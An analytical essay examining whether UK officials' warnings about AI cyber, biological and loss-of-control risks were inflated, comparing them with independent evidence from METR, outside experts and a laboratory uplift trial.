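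| Warning | Claim | Main hedge | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack, October 2023 | Faster and larger attacks | Full automation "unlikely" by 2025 | Forecast correct; models completed simulated attacks in spring 2026 |
| Cyberattack, April 2026 | Capabilities doubling every four months | Almost none | AISI's February figure was 4.7 months, for cyber tasks only; newer models beat that trend |
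| Biological misuse, October 2023 | Weapons could become easier to build | Current impact "still limited" | Large help on computer tasks, little measured in the laboratory with 2025 models |
| Loss of control, October 2023 | Possible and potentially catastrophic | "Hypothetical and hotly disputed" | No catastrophe; a serious incident in July 2026 |

If the 2023 papers erred in tone, they were too calm. They reported that "many, if not most" researchers outside the leading companies did not expect AI to match people generally within twenty years. That reassurance has held up less well than the warnings. The April 2026 letter and AISI's remark about novices in the laboratory lean toward alarm, in both cases more because of a missing caveat than because of any false statement.

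Caveats tended to disappear as a finding passed from technical staff to ministers. Sunak's speech omitted the caveats about biology, and the April letter omitted those about the doubling time, though Burnham kept AISI's "highly uncertain" when he addressed Parliament. Ministers gain from a striking message, so this is some evidence of INFLUENCE. It is not strong evidence, because anyone who turns a long technical document into a short speech will drop caveats, whether or not they gain from it.

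### People with no budget at stake

Independent evidence on the speed of AI progress doesn't suggest that officials' budgets inflate their estimates. If they did, people without such budgets should estimate slower progress. METR, an independent testing organisation, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete. From METR's results, AISI's staff calculated that this length doubles every 4.2 months, or every four months with Mythos included. That is slightly faster than AISI's 4.7 months for hacking, although software and hacking are different skills.

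Eric Rescorla, an engineer who edited the current version of the web's main encryption standard, has no institute to fund. In July, he concluded in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) that existing models were already capable enough to help attackers and could mount sophisticated attacks. His conclusion about hacking is at least as strong as anything in the ministers' letter.

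Outsiders overestimated the danger in biology by more than the British government did in 2023. Before the results of the laboratory trial were known, biology experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) predicted that 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the internet group would complete the central tasks, a gap of 15 percentage points. In fact, the internet group did better by about one point. The superforecasters did not run an agency that could grow as a result of their predictions. They may have given too much weight to models' scores in written tests. On one set of difficult virology questions, the leading model had scored 43.8 per cent and expert virologists 22.1 per cent.

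People with nothing to gain disagree so widely about loss of control that officials could find outside support for almost any view. The government sent its 2023 discussion paper to reviewers from both ends of the debate, including Yoshua Bengio, who thinks the danger is grave, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. The reviewers commented on the paper but did not endorse it. Showing Narayanan a draft is still some evidence that the government was not trying to inflate the threat, since he was likely to object if it did.

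Few of these outsiders are completely disinterested. METR would matter less if AI were harmless, and academics need grants. The laboratory trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that would probably have preferred a small effect, and Sentinel Bio, which funds work against biological threats and might have found a large one more useful. The funders advised on the design but did not control it. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance, and the people judging the samples did not know which group had produced them. Those precautions would have made it hard for either funder to get the result it wanted, and a government testing institute could adopt most of them.
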